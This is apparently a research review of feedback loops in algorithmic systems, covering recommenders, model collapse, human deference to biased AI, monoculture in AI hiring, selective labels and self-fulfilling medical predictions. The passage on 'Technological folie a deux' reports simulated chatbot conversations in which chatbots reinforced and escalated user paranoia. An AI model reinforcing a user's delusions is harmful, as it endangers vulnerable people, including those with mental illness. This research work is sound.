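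The trial compared a good recommender with a slightly better one, so it can't show whether having a recommender concentrates viewing in the first place. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, addressed that question with a statistical model of two million Netflix users. They estimated that recommending the same hits to everyone would raise the concentration index by 42.5%, and that going back to an algorithm of the kind Netflix used a decade earlier would raise it by 37.5%. Recommending titles at random would lower it by only 2.5%. (Netflix employed or paid all the researchers in both studies.)

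Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why people who are recommended a title are more likely to watch it than the average person who isn't. They attribute 51% of the difference to viewers who were already more inclined to watch, 42% to the system finding people whom a recommendation would sway, and only 7% to the effect that showing the title would have on anyone. But the model infers that inclination from what people have watched before, some of which was influenced by earlier recommendations, so an effect that built up over years of recommendations would count partly as existing taste.

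User choice also seems to matter a great deal in news. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) examined six months of records from a news app and found that people's clicks covered a narrower range of topics than their recommendations did. Only 11.3% of the clicked articles were on the user's recommendation list for that day, compared with 9.1% expected by chance, and many clicks came through other parts of the app, such as headlines and category tabs. The records don't show whether people saw the recommendations before they clicked, so we can't tell from them what caused the narrowing.

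Weng and colleagues' simulated diners follow a recommendation on every trip, which puts them near the opposite extreme from the app's users. Netflix's users are closer to the diners, with about 80% of viewing hours coming from recommendations. A recommender that people mostly ignore has little influence on its own training data, so its feedback loop is weak.

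## Models and people learning from machine output

Recommenders learn from people's clicks, but other models learn from earlier models' output, such as tags that software attached to photographs or web pages that a chatbot wrote. They can then reproduce the earlier models' mistakes. Whether those mistakes grow depends partly on how a model turns probabilities into answers.

Suppose people have labelled 53% of a set of faces "sad" and the rest "happy", and nothing in the pictures predicts which label a face got. A model that always gives the most likely label calls every face sad and agrees with the people 53% of the time. A model that samples labels at the rates found in the training data calls 53% of the faces sad and agrees with the people 50.2% of the time (0.53² + 0.47²). A developer who picks the first model gains about three percentage points of accuracy but turns a 53–47 split into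 100–0. If the pictures made the right label obvious, the two models would give nearly the same answers, so the exaggeration comes from the hard cases.

### When the errors stop growing

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out what happens when a model's answers join its own training data. In each round, people label m new examples, the current model labels another k, and the developer retrains on everything gathered so far. The bias might be the share of women in medical photographs who get the label "nurse". The calibration error, δ, is the most by which a model's bias can differ from the bias in its training data. If δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows, the model's bias never moves further from the people's than

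δ × (m + k) / m

The gain equation gives the same limit. Each new model adds an error of up to δ and keeps part of the previous model's excess, in proportion to the share of labels that came from a model. That share, k/(m + k), is the gain, and δ is the push, so the excess settles at δ/(1 − gain). If people supply half the new labels, the excess can reach 2δ, and if they supply a fifth, it can reach 5δ. The gain stays below 1 as long as people supply some of the new labels.

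This limit is useful only when δ is small. A good sampler has a δ near zero. For the 53% faces, a model that gives the most likely label immediately has an error of 47 points, and fresh human labels don't reduce it. If people supply half the labels, the dataset settles at 76.5% sad, but the model labels every face sad, as it would at 53%.

Taori and Hashimoto ran three experiments, with very different results. In the first, half the pictures showed dogs and the rest belonged to nine other categories. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Its accuracy had also improved, because the dataset had grown tenfold. The model always chose the most likely label, yet it behaved much like one that picks labels at random in proportion to their probability. The proposed explanation, still a conjecture,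 is that a network that fits its training data almost perfectly also reproduces the mix of labels in ambiguous cases.

The second experiment used pictures of activities such as cooking. For activities where people had labelled 60% to 80% of the subjects as female (70% on average), the first model labelled 90% as female. After 16 rounds, that share rose to 97% when the model supplied most of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. For activities with a male majority, the share labelled female fell. Feedback therefore added five to seven points to the first model's 20-point error, so testing that model once would have caught most of the problem.

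In the third, the language model GPT-2 completed sentences, either by sampling or by beam search, which looks for the likeliest continuation. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per completion had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam-search increase exceeded the limit the researchers had predicted from the first model's error. However, the beam-search completions started out less toxic than the human text and became even less toxic. Feedback amplifies a model's departure from its data, which can be harmless or even welcome.

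### Losing rare groups

Researchers use "model collapse" to describe the deterioration of models trained on other models' output, but they disagree on what counts. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists eight definitions. The definition that matters most for disparities is the disappearance of rare cases, which leaves a model able to handle only common ones.

Sampling does not fully prevent this. Suppose each model learns from 1,000 examples generated by the one before, and ten of the first 1,000 concern a small group. Even with perfect sampling, that number changes by chance from one model to the next. If it reaches zero, no later model can learn about the group. The group's expected share stays at 1%, as in Pólya's urn, but here the share always ends at 0% or 100%, so the group has a 99% chance of eventually vanishing.

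This takes about 110 generations on average with 1,000 examples and about 110,000 with a million, so chance alone is too slow to matter in large datasets. Models that underproduce the group are a much greater threat to it. If each model generates the group at half the rate in its training data, the group's share falls from 1% to 0.001% in ten generations, regardless of dataset size.

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) built chains of image generators, each trained on its predecessor's pictures. When the chain began with celebrity photographs, one gender's share of the generated faces eventually fell to 0%. But the pictures were already useless for training a classifier by the fifth generation, so the group disappeared as part of a general breakdown. The balance between groups shifted in only two of the four datasets, and on another set of faces it held steady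 even as the pictures deteriorated.

They also built chains of classifiers, each trained on the labels assigned by the one before it. They used two sets of digits, with the digits' colours standing in for social groups. Accuracy fell by 10 to 15 percentage points over 40 generations. On one of the sets, the gaps between the groups in favourable decisions and in error rates each widened by about 20 points.

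A developer could easily have missed the difference in error rates, because it almost disappeared when Wyllie and colleagues tested each classifier against its predecessor's labels instead of the original ones. Accuracy on the predecessor's labels was nearly 100% because the classifiers had become very good at reproducing one another's mistakes.

### What human data changes

Human data can keep a shrinking group from disappearing. In the example where each model halves the group's share, suppose half of each new dataset comes from people, and 1% of their examples concern the group. The group's share of the training data then settles at 0.67%, and its share of the model's output at 0.33%, a third of its share in the human data.

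Wyllie and colleagues similarly found that using equal amounts of real and generated data greatly slowed the damage but did not stop it. In their simulation, the real data also changed, because people whom the classifier treated badly stopped contributing data.

Experiments that discard all the real data after each round can therefore exaggerate the danger. *Position* (2026), a paper about communities with little text online, cites work from 2025 to argue that the most catastrophic collapses are often artefacts of this design. The paper's greater concern is models that still write fluently but handle only common patterns. It also warns that developers who clean their data may delete authentic but rare or reclaimed language while leaving machine text in place. The resulting dataset can contain plenty of human writing but very little from the people most at risk.

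How human text enters the training data also matters. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model for five rounds on biographies it had partly written. Each biography began with about 30 word fragments of human text, and the model wrote the rest, on average 52% of the total. They then asked the model to choose a person's profession from two options, such as nurse and physician, and compared its success for men and women in the same profession. Their score for the gap between men and women rose from 13.2 to 19.4.

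People wrote nearly half the text, but only the openings, so the model saw no new human endings to correct its own. In Taori and Hashimoto's formula, m is the number of complete examples from people, so it would not include a human opening with a machine ending.

Proskurina and colleagues tried four versions of this process. In all four, the gap widened in the first round while the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by less than two points, so a developer who tracked only general ability would have missed the change. In one version, where the model wrote whole biographies after reading three human examples, the gap score rose to 18.8 and then fell back to 13.5. By then the model was also choosing the right profession less often, and its MMLU score had dropped to about the level of guessing, so some of the apparent recovery may only reflect worse performance for everyone. The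 model had only half a billion parameters, so we can't tell from this experiment how a much larger one would behave.

Human text is shrinking as a share of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24% of crawlable pages contained text written or edited by AI by August 2026. That share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. Under the formula, an error would grow by a third if a quarter of all new training examples came from models, and fivefold if 80% did.

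That is only a rough guide, because many of those pages mix human and machine writing, developers filter what they collect, and the share among new pages is probably higher than among all pages. AI text was more common in English than in other languages taken together, which might give some smaller languages more time. Visokay and colleagues measured how much AI text there is but did not test whether it widens any gap between groups.

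### People who work with a biased model

People also learn from machine output. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on this with 1,401 participants. In the main one, 50 people saw each array of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people called 53% of all the arrays more sad. A neural network trained on their answers called 65% of new arrays more sad.

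Another 50 people then judged arrays alongside the network. On their own, they had called 49.9% of arrays sad. With the network, this rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. Participants gave these answers before they saw the network's answer for that array, so the rise reflected a shift in their own judgement rather than copying.

The network exaggerated the bias because it learned from noisy answers, which Glickman and Sharot showed by training it on different sets of labels. Bias here means the number of percentage points by which the share of "sad" answers exceeded 50%.

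| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct labels with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random labels with a slight lean | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The last row matches the calculation at the start of this section. The labels contained no information except that 53% of them were "sad", and the network classified everything as sad. With nearly perfect labels, the same 3-point bias did not grow. A developer could therefore reduce this kind of exaggeration by making the labels more reliable, even without removing the bias in them.

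People who learned from the first group's answers did not exaggerate them in the same way. This second group called 54.8% of new arrays sad, which was not significantly different from the first group's share. A third group then worked with the second group's answers, and their own judgements hardly changed.

The difference arose partly because the network leaned much further towards "sad" than the human partners did, and partly because participants deferred to it more. They changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network and in 11% of disagreements with a person. When the researchers presented human answers as coming from an AI, they did so in 32% of disagreements. Bias also grew in the two conditions with false labels, reaching about 55% in the last block of both, but it grew less than when people knowingly worked with the network.

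In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm cut the average error of the estimates they made before seeing its answer from 15.0 percentage points to 13.5. An algorithm that overstated the percentage by 25 points raised their own estimates by about 2 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both had influenced them equally.

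The image generator Stable Diffusion depicted financial managers as white men 85% of the time. In one experiment, after people looked at these pictures, the share of trials in which they picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, that share fell by about one percentage point. But the participants knew that the pictures were supposed to show financial managers, so some may have treated them as information about the job or guessed what the researchers expected.

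### Advice that reverses a stereotype

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) describes four later experiments in which 782 people chose character traits to fit the faces of strangers, first alone and then with recommendations they believed came from an AI. Without recommendations, they already tended to choose stereotypically male traits for men and stereotypically female traits for women. Recommendations that followed these stereotypes strengthened the tendency, and recommendations that contradicted them reversed it.

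In the second experiment, participants' choices reflected 46% of the bias in stereotypical recommendations but only 29% of the bias in counter-stereotypical ones. They were especially reluctant to accept stereotypically female traits for men. When GPT-3.5 turned the traits into short descriptions, the figures were 51% and 45%, and the difference was no longer significant. Neutral descriptions removed the original bias in one experiment but not in the next.

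Allan and colleagues call the increase amplification, but their experiments had only one step and no feedback. The recommendations also stayed on screen while people chose, so the results measure how far people follow advice. Glickman and Sharot's design provides better evidence of learning because their participants answered before seeing the AI's response.

### The loop over years

The gain of a loop between a model and its users is the factor by which the model multiplies the bias, times the share of the model's bias that people take on. In the face experiment, the network multiplied the bias by about five, and by the last block people had taken on roughly three quarters of the network's bias, which gives a gain of nearly four. In the dot experiment, people took on less than a tenth of the algorithm's bias in 30 trials, and about a fifth in a longer follow-up. If a network learned from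 clean labels and did not amplify the bias, the bias would fade at any of these rates.

Even a gain of nearly four would soon fall, because this bias can't exceed 50 points. Glickman and Sharot never retrained the network on data from the people it had influenced, so they did not test a second round of the loop. They also leave open whether the effect persists once people stop using the system.

Laboratory tasks like these can show that biased output changes people's judgements, and can separate the effect of the answers from the effect of the label "AI", but they can't show how much of the change would remain after years of use. A doctor or loan officer eventually learns how some cases turned out and hears from colleagues who disagree, which could weaken a bias, but might also consult the same system thousands of times, which could strengthen it.

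Conversations with chatbots may form a faster feedback loop, because each reply depends on what the user has already written. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) suggest that chatbots and users can reinforce each other's beliefs, and that people with some mental illnesses are at greater risk. In 300 simulated conversations, paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. But GPT-4o-mini generated both sides, so the simulations provide evidence of how chatbots respond to paranoia but don't test how people respond to chatbots. Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns in patients at their clinics, though they caution that such cases can't establish what caused the illness.

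None of these studies followed the full loop outside a laboratory, from a biased model to the people who use it and back into the training data of a more biased model. According to Taori and Hashimoto, Google researchers worried enough about one such loop to start watermarking machine translations so that later models would not learn from them. That precaution is not evidence that a bias had grown. To observe the whole loop, a researcher would need successive versions of a model, judgements from people before and after they used each version, and a record of which judgements went into training the next version.

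## When many institutions use the same algorithm

An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can apply to another. How much this helps depends on whether the employers make the same mistakes. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, about 0.03% of qualified applicants (0.2⁵) are rejected by all five. If all five use one score that always gives the same answer for the same person, they all reject the same 20%.

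Each employer has a 20% error rate whether the employers make independent errors or use the shared score, so an audit of any one of them would find no difference. But nearly every qualified person gets at least one acceptance when the errors are independent, while a fifth of them get none with the shared score.

Sharing an algorithm also changes the gap between groups. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects 20% of one group and 25% of another. If their errors are independent, all five wrongly reject 0.03% of the first group and 0.10% of the second. If they use the same score, all five wrongly reject 20% and 25%. The gap grows from less than a tenth of a percentage point to 5 points, although the ratio between the two rates falls from about three to 1.25.

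Algorithmic monoculture means many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or closely related ones. Systemic rejection means a person is rejected everywhere they apply. Neither requires feedback, because nothing about the applicant has to change between applications. Feedback begins if early rejections make later ones more likely.

### One vendor and 156 employers

The main field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The study uses four years of records, ending in December 2022, from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The data cover 3.4 million people who sent 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

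To build a model for an employer, pymetrics trains it to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current staff in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those above 0.5, on average 58% of the applicants for a position. It stores applicants' game results and reuses them for 330 days, so playing badly once affects every pymetrics application a person makes in that period.

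Bommasani and colleagues count an applicant as systemically rejected if the models recommended them for none of the positions they applied for. This happened to 10% of people who applied for four positions and 4% of those who applied for ten. For every number of applications, the observed rate was higher than it would be if rejections at different positions were independent. As a rough guide, with independent rejections and a 42% rejection rate at each position, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four positions and about 0.02% from all ten.

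The 4% figure is based on only 522 people, about 21 of whom got no recommendation, while the 10% figure is based on nearly 36,000. Most applicants (84%) appear in the data only once, so their records can't show whether other positions would have rejected them too.

Little of the excess comes from employers using the same model. Companies shared 42 of the models, but very few people applied to two employers that used the same one. The more common cause is probably that separate models gave similar weight to the same stored game results.

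It is harder to tell how much of the excess comes from having a single vendor. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) notes that people can get the same answer everywhere even without a shared algorithm. Suppose five employers decide separately, and each rejects 30% of applicants who interview badly and 10% of those who interview well. If the two groups are the same size, each employer still rejects 20% overall, but 0.12% of applicants are rejected everywhere, about four times the share expected if the rejections were statistically independent.

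Bommasani and colleagues address this with data from an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 applications from fictitious people to 108 large American companies. The fictitious applicants were rejected everywhere about as often as the baseline predicted. But the economists had made the applications equally appealing apart from traits such as race, gender and age. Real applicants also have lasting differences in skill, which lead independent recruiters to agree about them, so the comparison can't show how often such recruiters would agree about real people.

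The researchers also ran a test that would be impossible with human recruiters. They had pymetrics score 939 randomly chosen applicants with 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each person, so nobody was shut out completely. But someone with only 52 recommendations who applied for ten randomly chosen jobs would be rejected from all ten about a third of the time. In a more realistic version, people applied only for jobs linked by shared applicants to the ones they had really chosen, and they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%. They would have needed 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

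### What the pooled figures hid

In an earlier analysis, pymetrics researchers combined all positions and found no racial difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled their data, but not when they tested each position separately.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% |
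| Ratio to the white rate of 58.3% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had matched the highest group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

A position counts here only if it fails the four-fifths rule and the difference is statistically significant after correcting for the many positions tested. Only 40% of applicants reported their race, and the analysis leaves out positions where fewer than 30 applicants did, so it may miss some disparities.

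Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, illustrates the effect of pooling positions with a model that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. The paper's counts suggest that dilution by positions without a disparity matters more than cancellation, since 82 positions have adverse impact on Black applicants and only 4 have adverse impact on white applicants. For example, if ten positions are equally popular and a model recommends 60% of both groups for nine of them, but 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants for the tenth, the pooled ratio of Black to white recommendation rates is 0.95, although the ratio for the tenth position is 0.5.

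The records end at the recommendation, so they don't show whom the employers hired, whether the rejected applicants would have done the job well, or what happened to anyone's career. In *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), an interview with the researchers, Bana says that the study has no causal evidence and guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She adds that the models learn from each firm's current employees, who may not be very diverse. Refitting a model to employees it had recommended would create a feedback loop, but the researchers did not test for one.

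### Different models, similar answers

Employers who buy from different vendors may still get similar decisions if the vendors' models learned from similar data. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested this with language models from ten providers. Each model repeatedly chose which of two invented candidates to interview for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers changed one candidate's name and graduation date to signal race, gender and age. They counted that candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more than half the time.

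The base models, trained only to predict text, excluded 5.6% of candidates. After post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, they excluded 17.3%. If every model had decided by tossing a coin, the figure would have been about 1%. If the models had always agreed, it would have been about 50%, because one of the two candidates always loses.

Most of the added agreement had little to do with demographic bias. The average correlation between two models' choices, averaged over race, gender and age, rose by 0.38, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.09. Post-trained models' choices also depended more on how well a candidate's skills and experience fitted the job, so in some cases nine or ten models may have agreed because one candidate was weaker.

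The most consistent change in bias concerned age. Post-training lowered the callback rate for older candidates by 3.6 percentage points relative to younger ones, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. Among the eight groups defined by race, gender and age, the gap between the highest and lowest exclusion rates grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, although the ratio between those rates fell from nearly three to under two.

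In this test, all ten models compared the candidate with the same rival. A real applicant meets different rivals at different employers, so 17.3% is not an estimate of the share of applicants who would fail everywhere. Bone and colleagues also used fairly small open models and short profiles instead of full CVs.

### Applications written by a model

Many applicants now use language models to write their applications, which is another reason different screening models can make the same decisions. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs that people had written before such tools were common and had several models rewrite the summary at the top. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human-written one for the same person.

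After adjustments for writing quality, self-preference ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models. These figures are differences between two probabilities, so 67% means that a model picked its own summary about five times in six, and 82% means about nine times in ten. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own summaries. But the models judged only the summaries, where style matters most, and they did not consistently favour their own writing over another model's.

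In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) studied applicants who all use AI. Nine models scored cover letters written by eleven models. The scoring models gave their highest scores to broadly the same writing models, mainly because they favoured the same features, such as readability and closeness to the job advertisement. An applicant whose AI tool writes lower-scoring letters could therefore be at a disadvantage with several employers, even if each employer used a different screening model.

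The effect was much smaller when the screening model was also given the CV. The largest average advantage for any writer fell from 0.45 to 0.12 points on a ten-point scale. In the worst pairing, all the strong candidates used a small model that runs on a laptop and all the weaker ones used a favoured commercial model. About 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates then lost their place on the shortlist, in addition to about two who would have lost it anyway because of noise in the scores.

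Applicants may respond by switching to the favoured tool. Suppose 1,000 equally good people compete for 100 interviews, and users of that tool are 1.5 times as likely to get one as everyone else. The chance for non-users falls from 9.5% when 10% of applicants use the tool to 6.9% when 90% do. The benefit of switching also shrinks, from 4.8 percentage points to 3.4. Once everyone has switched, they all have a 10% chance, the same as if no one had.

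A gap between groups would therefore open while one group adopted the tool faster and close if the other caught up. It could last if some people couldn't afford the tool or didn't want to use it. It could also grow if employers retrained their screening models on the applications of people they had hired, because those applications would increasingly share one style. Xu and colleagues warn that repeated hiring could entrench a favoured style in this way, but neither they nor Pagan and colleagues (2026) followed applicants or employers through a second round of hiring.

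### The case for a shared algorithm

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that sharing an algorithm doesn't necessarily exclude more people from work. Employers have a roughly fixed number of vacancies, and one person can't fill several of them. If all employers rank applicants identically, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the next, and so on. The same number of people are left without a job as if each employer had its own ranking, although they may be different people. The five employers at the start of this section differ because they apply a fixed cut-off, even if it leaves vacancies unfilled.

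Separate rankings don't guarantee that people take turns being unemployed, either. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires one person. A and C get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, A and C are hired again and B is still out of work. If the firms had shared one ranking, reversing it would have changed who missed out. This argument assumes that scores keep up with changes in people, but a company that reuses game results for 330 days can miss improvements made in that time.

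A shared algorithm can also be more accurate if it combines what different firms know. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, firms hired the best people when they averaged all their estimates into one score. Firms that used separate estimates did almost as well, and firms that shared a single ordinary estimate did worst. Averaging helps because independent errors tend to cancel. It would not remove a bias that most of the estimates share, such as the one against older candidates in Bone and colleagues' experiment.

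Auditors can test one algorithm more easily than thousands of recruiters, and a vendor that corrects a shared model corrects it for every client. Bommasani and colleagues could rescore the same people with 495 models only because one company held all the models. The pymetrics case also shows the limits of this advantage, since the company found no problem in its pooled analysis.

Hedden and Raghavan think perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it can fail to explore. If a shared system underrates some kind of applicant, every employer may stop hiring such people, much as the pessimistic bank never lent to one group. If employers use separate systems, some will probably have better luck with these applicants and keep hiring them. They prove a version of this for a simple model in which everyone picks whichever of two options has done better so far. Over a long enough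 period, separate groups are more likely than one group with shared information to produce the evidence that identifies the better option. Employers have to try more people because they need to fill vacancies, but in simulations of hiring, a single ordinary system still learned less than separate ones.

### From rejection to lasting disadvantage

None of these studies shows that systemic rejection leaves people worse off years later. It would do so only if the rejections kept people out of work longer or pushed them into worse jobs, and this weakened their later applications. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research finding that long unemployment lowers a person's chance of getting interviews, but nobody has measured whether rejection by a shared algorithm makes unemployment longer. Someone pymetrics never recommended may have found an equally good job a week later at a company that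 didn't use it.

Whether the disparity grows depends on whether one rejection makes the next more likely. If a rejection has no effect on the next application, a shared score repeats the same mistake at every employer that uses it, and the harm ends when the score changes. If each rejection prolongs unemployment and employers hold that against the applicant, the harm can outlast the algorithm and spread to employers that never used it.

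A researcher could test this by linking a vendor's scores to employment and earnings records, then following people who scored just below and just above the cut-off. The effect may be small for someone who sent one application through the vendor and dozens elsewhere. It would matter most for people in occupations where nearly every employer uses the same vendor. The pymetrics data can't be used to identify these people because they include only applications made through pymetrics.

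## What a deployed system's own records cannot show

The long-run effect of an AI system is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the system or with a different one (the counterfactual). An organisation that has run a system for years usually has plenty of data about the system's scores, the decisions made and what happened next, but these records cover only what happened. Collecting more of them makes the organisation's estimates more precise, but doesn't fill in the outcomes that its own decisions prevented anyone from observing.

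### Refused applicants

A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, a problem called selective labels. If it receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups and approves half of each, its records can contain repayment outcomes for at most 500 applicants per group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 500 | 500 |
| Approved, then defaulted | 50 | 50 |
| Error rate among approved applicants | 10% | 10% |
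| Refused, but would have repaid | 100 | 250 |
| Error rate among all applicants | 15% | 30% |
| Share of good borrowers who got a loan | 82% | 64% |

The lender can fill in only the first three rows, and an audit of those rows would find no disparity, even though the lender makes twice as many mistakes about group B. Half the people it refuses in that group would have repaid, compared with a fifth in group A. A million applications would let the lender estimate the 10% default rate very precisely but give it no more information about the people it refused. Police patrol records have a similar gap.

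*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (May 2026) proves that, under three common definitions of fairness, equality among accepted applicants doesn't guarantee equality among all applicants. The clearest case is equal opportunity, which here requires that good borrowers be approved at the same rate in every group. Among people who got loans, that rate is always 100%, so a lender that checks the rule only on its own borrowers always passes.

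In the paper's lending simulation, three algorithms designed to limit disparity relied on such checks and ended up with equal-opportunity gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points, compared with 38 for an algorithm optimized only for profit. Researchers' test data often have related flaws. The paper cites an audit that found selection bias, a broader category that includes selective labels, in 85% of the standard fairness datasets it examined.

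### Filling in the missing outcomes

The paper's remedy starts with a second model that predicts what refused applicants would have done. The lender then uses real outcomes for its borrowers and predicted outcomes for everyone else. For the gap between groups in the share of people who would repay, this gives

estimated gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

where r is the share of a group that the lender refuses, ε is the average amount by which the second model overestimates repayment among those people, and 1 and 0 stand for the two groups. In the table, 70% of group B and 55% of group A would repay, a true gap of 15 points. Suppose the second model predicts that 20% of refused applicants in both groups would repay. That is right for A and 30 points too low for B. Since the lender refuses half of each group, the mistake subtracts 15 points, and the estimated gap is zero.

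A lender can reduce this distortion by predicting better, or by refusing fewer people in the group whose outcomes it predicts badly. To keep the true gap below 5 points, the paper requires both the estimated gap and the possible distortion to stay below 2.5. Nobody can observe the distortion directly, so the method estimates an upper limit for it from past borrowers who resemble the refused applicants. If the lender approved one in ten people with a certain kind of record, for example, each of those borrowers represents nine people it refused. The resulting algorithm, SELLF, is also penalized when the people it refuses differ too much from those it has accepted, which makes it more likely to approve some doubtful applicants.

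In the lending simulation, SELLF cut the gap to 3 points, but the lender's funds grew less. They started at 1,000 and averaged 1,246 under SELLF, compared with 1,625 under the algorithm that optimised only for profit. In a simulation of admissions to an exam preparation programme, SELLF left a 12-point gap between groups in the chance of passing, well above the 5-point target. An algorithm with access to every outcome did no better, so missing labels were not the main obstacle there.

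The method's guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Everyone the lender might refuse must have had some chance of approval in the past. A bank that has always refused everyone below a fixed cut-off fails this condition.
- The recorded features must capture whatever links decisions to repayment. If loan officers turned people down because of something relevant in an interview that never reached the file, borrowers with similar files are a poor guide to the people refused.
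- The relationship between a person's features and their chance of repaying must stay the same over time.
- The decision must not immediately change whether the person can repay, which rules out defaults caused by a high interest rate.

The paper tested a mild violation of the condition about past approvals by automatically refusing anyone whose chance of approval under the algorithm was below 25%. The gap in the lending simulation rose only to 5 points. SELLF's reliance on trial and error is a bigger practical problem. It learned from 500,000 simulated steps, and the paper acknowledges that learning this way may be infeasible when decisions have serious consequences for real people.

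### Accurate predictions that do harm

Records can mislead even when they include everyone's outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict who will survive for six months and reserves the treatment for patients with the best outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond best to it.

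Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 70 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group survived for six months. The treatment does nothing for slow-growing tumours, so 70 of that group still survive under the new policy, but only 30 of the fast group do. Twenty more people die within six months, and the survival gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points to 40.

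The model nevertheless appears to have improved. One common measure of such models, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because withholding treatment widened the gap between the two groups' outcomes.

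A calibration check, which compares predicted rates with actual ones, would at least show that something had changed, because the model predicted 50% survival for the fast group and only 30% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, then deployment either didn't change treatment decisions or changed them only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect. Good calibration throughout is therefore a sign that the model has made no difference to patients.

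The hospital might retrain the model to fix its poor calibration. The new model would predict 70% and 30%, match the new data perfectly, and lead to the same decisions. By then the hospital's recent records would contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so they could not show that treatment would have helped.

This hospital is hypothetical, although doctors do use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer to avoid treatment they expect to be futile. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could keep or improve their AUC, sometimes by more than 0.1, even when treatment effects weren't extreme. The experiments don't show how often this happens in real hospitals. The same process could prolong unequal care. If a hospital has treated one group badly, an accurate model predicts worse outcomes for that group, and doctors who reserve a scarce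 treatment for patients with a good outlook may then withhold it from the group's members.

In the earlier loan model, a bank's pricing helped its predictions come true. This is a case of a more general result from 1954. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome responds to a public forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true after it is published. Suppose 10% of a bank's customers would withdraw their savings anyway, and each percentage point in a published forecast adds another 0.8 points. A forecast of 50% would come true, but the forecast itself would have caused 40 of those 50 points.

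### Warnings that look wrong because they worked

The opposite problem arises when staff prevent what a model predicts. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. In a trial run where nobody sees the warnings, 50 of the flagged patients and 45 of the other 900 deteriorate. The hospital then turns the warnings on for a similar group, and early treatment protects 40 of the 50 flagged patients who would otherwise have deteriorated.

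Now only 10% of warnings precede a deterioration, down from 50%, and the AUC falls from 0.74 to 0.54, hardly better than guessing. A manager who saw only those figures might switch the system off, and 40 more patients in every 1,000 would then deteriorate.

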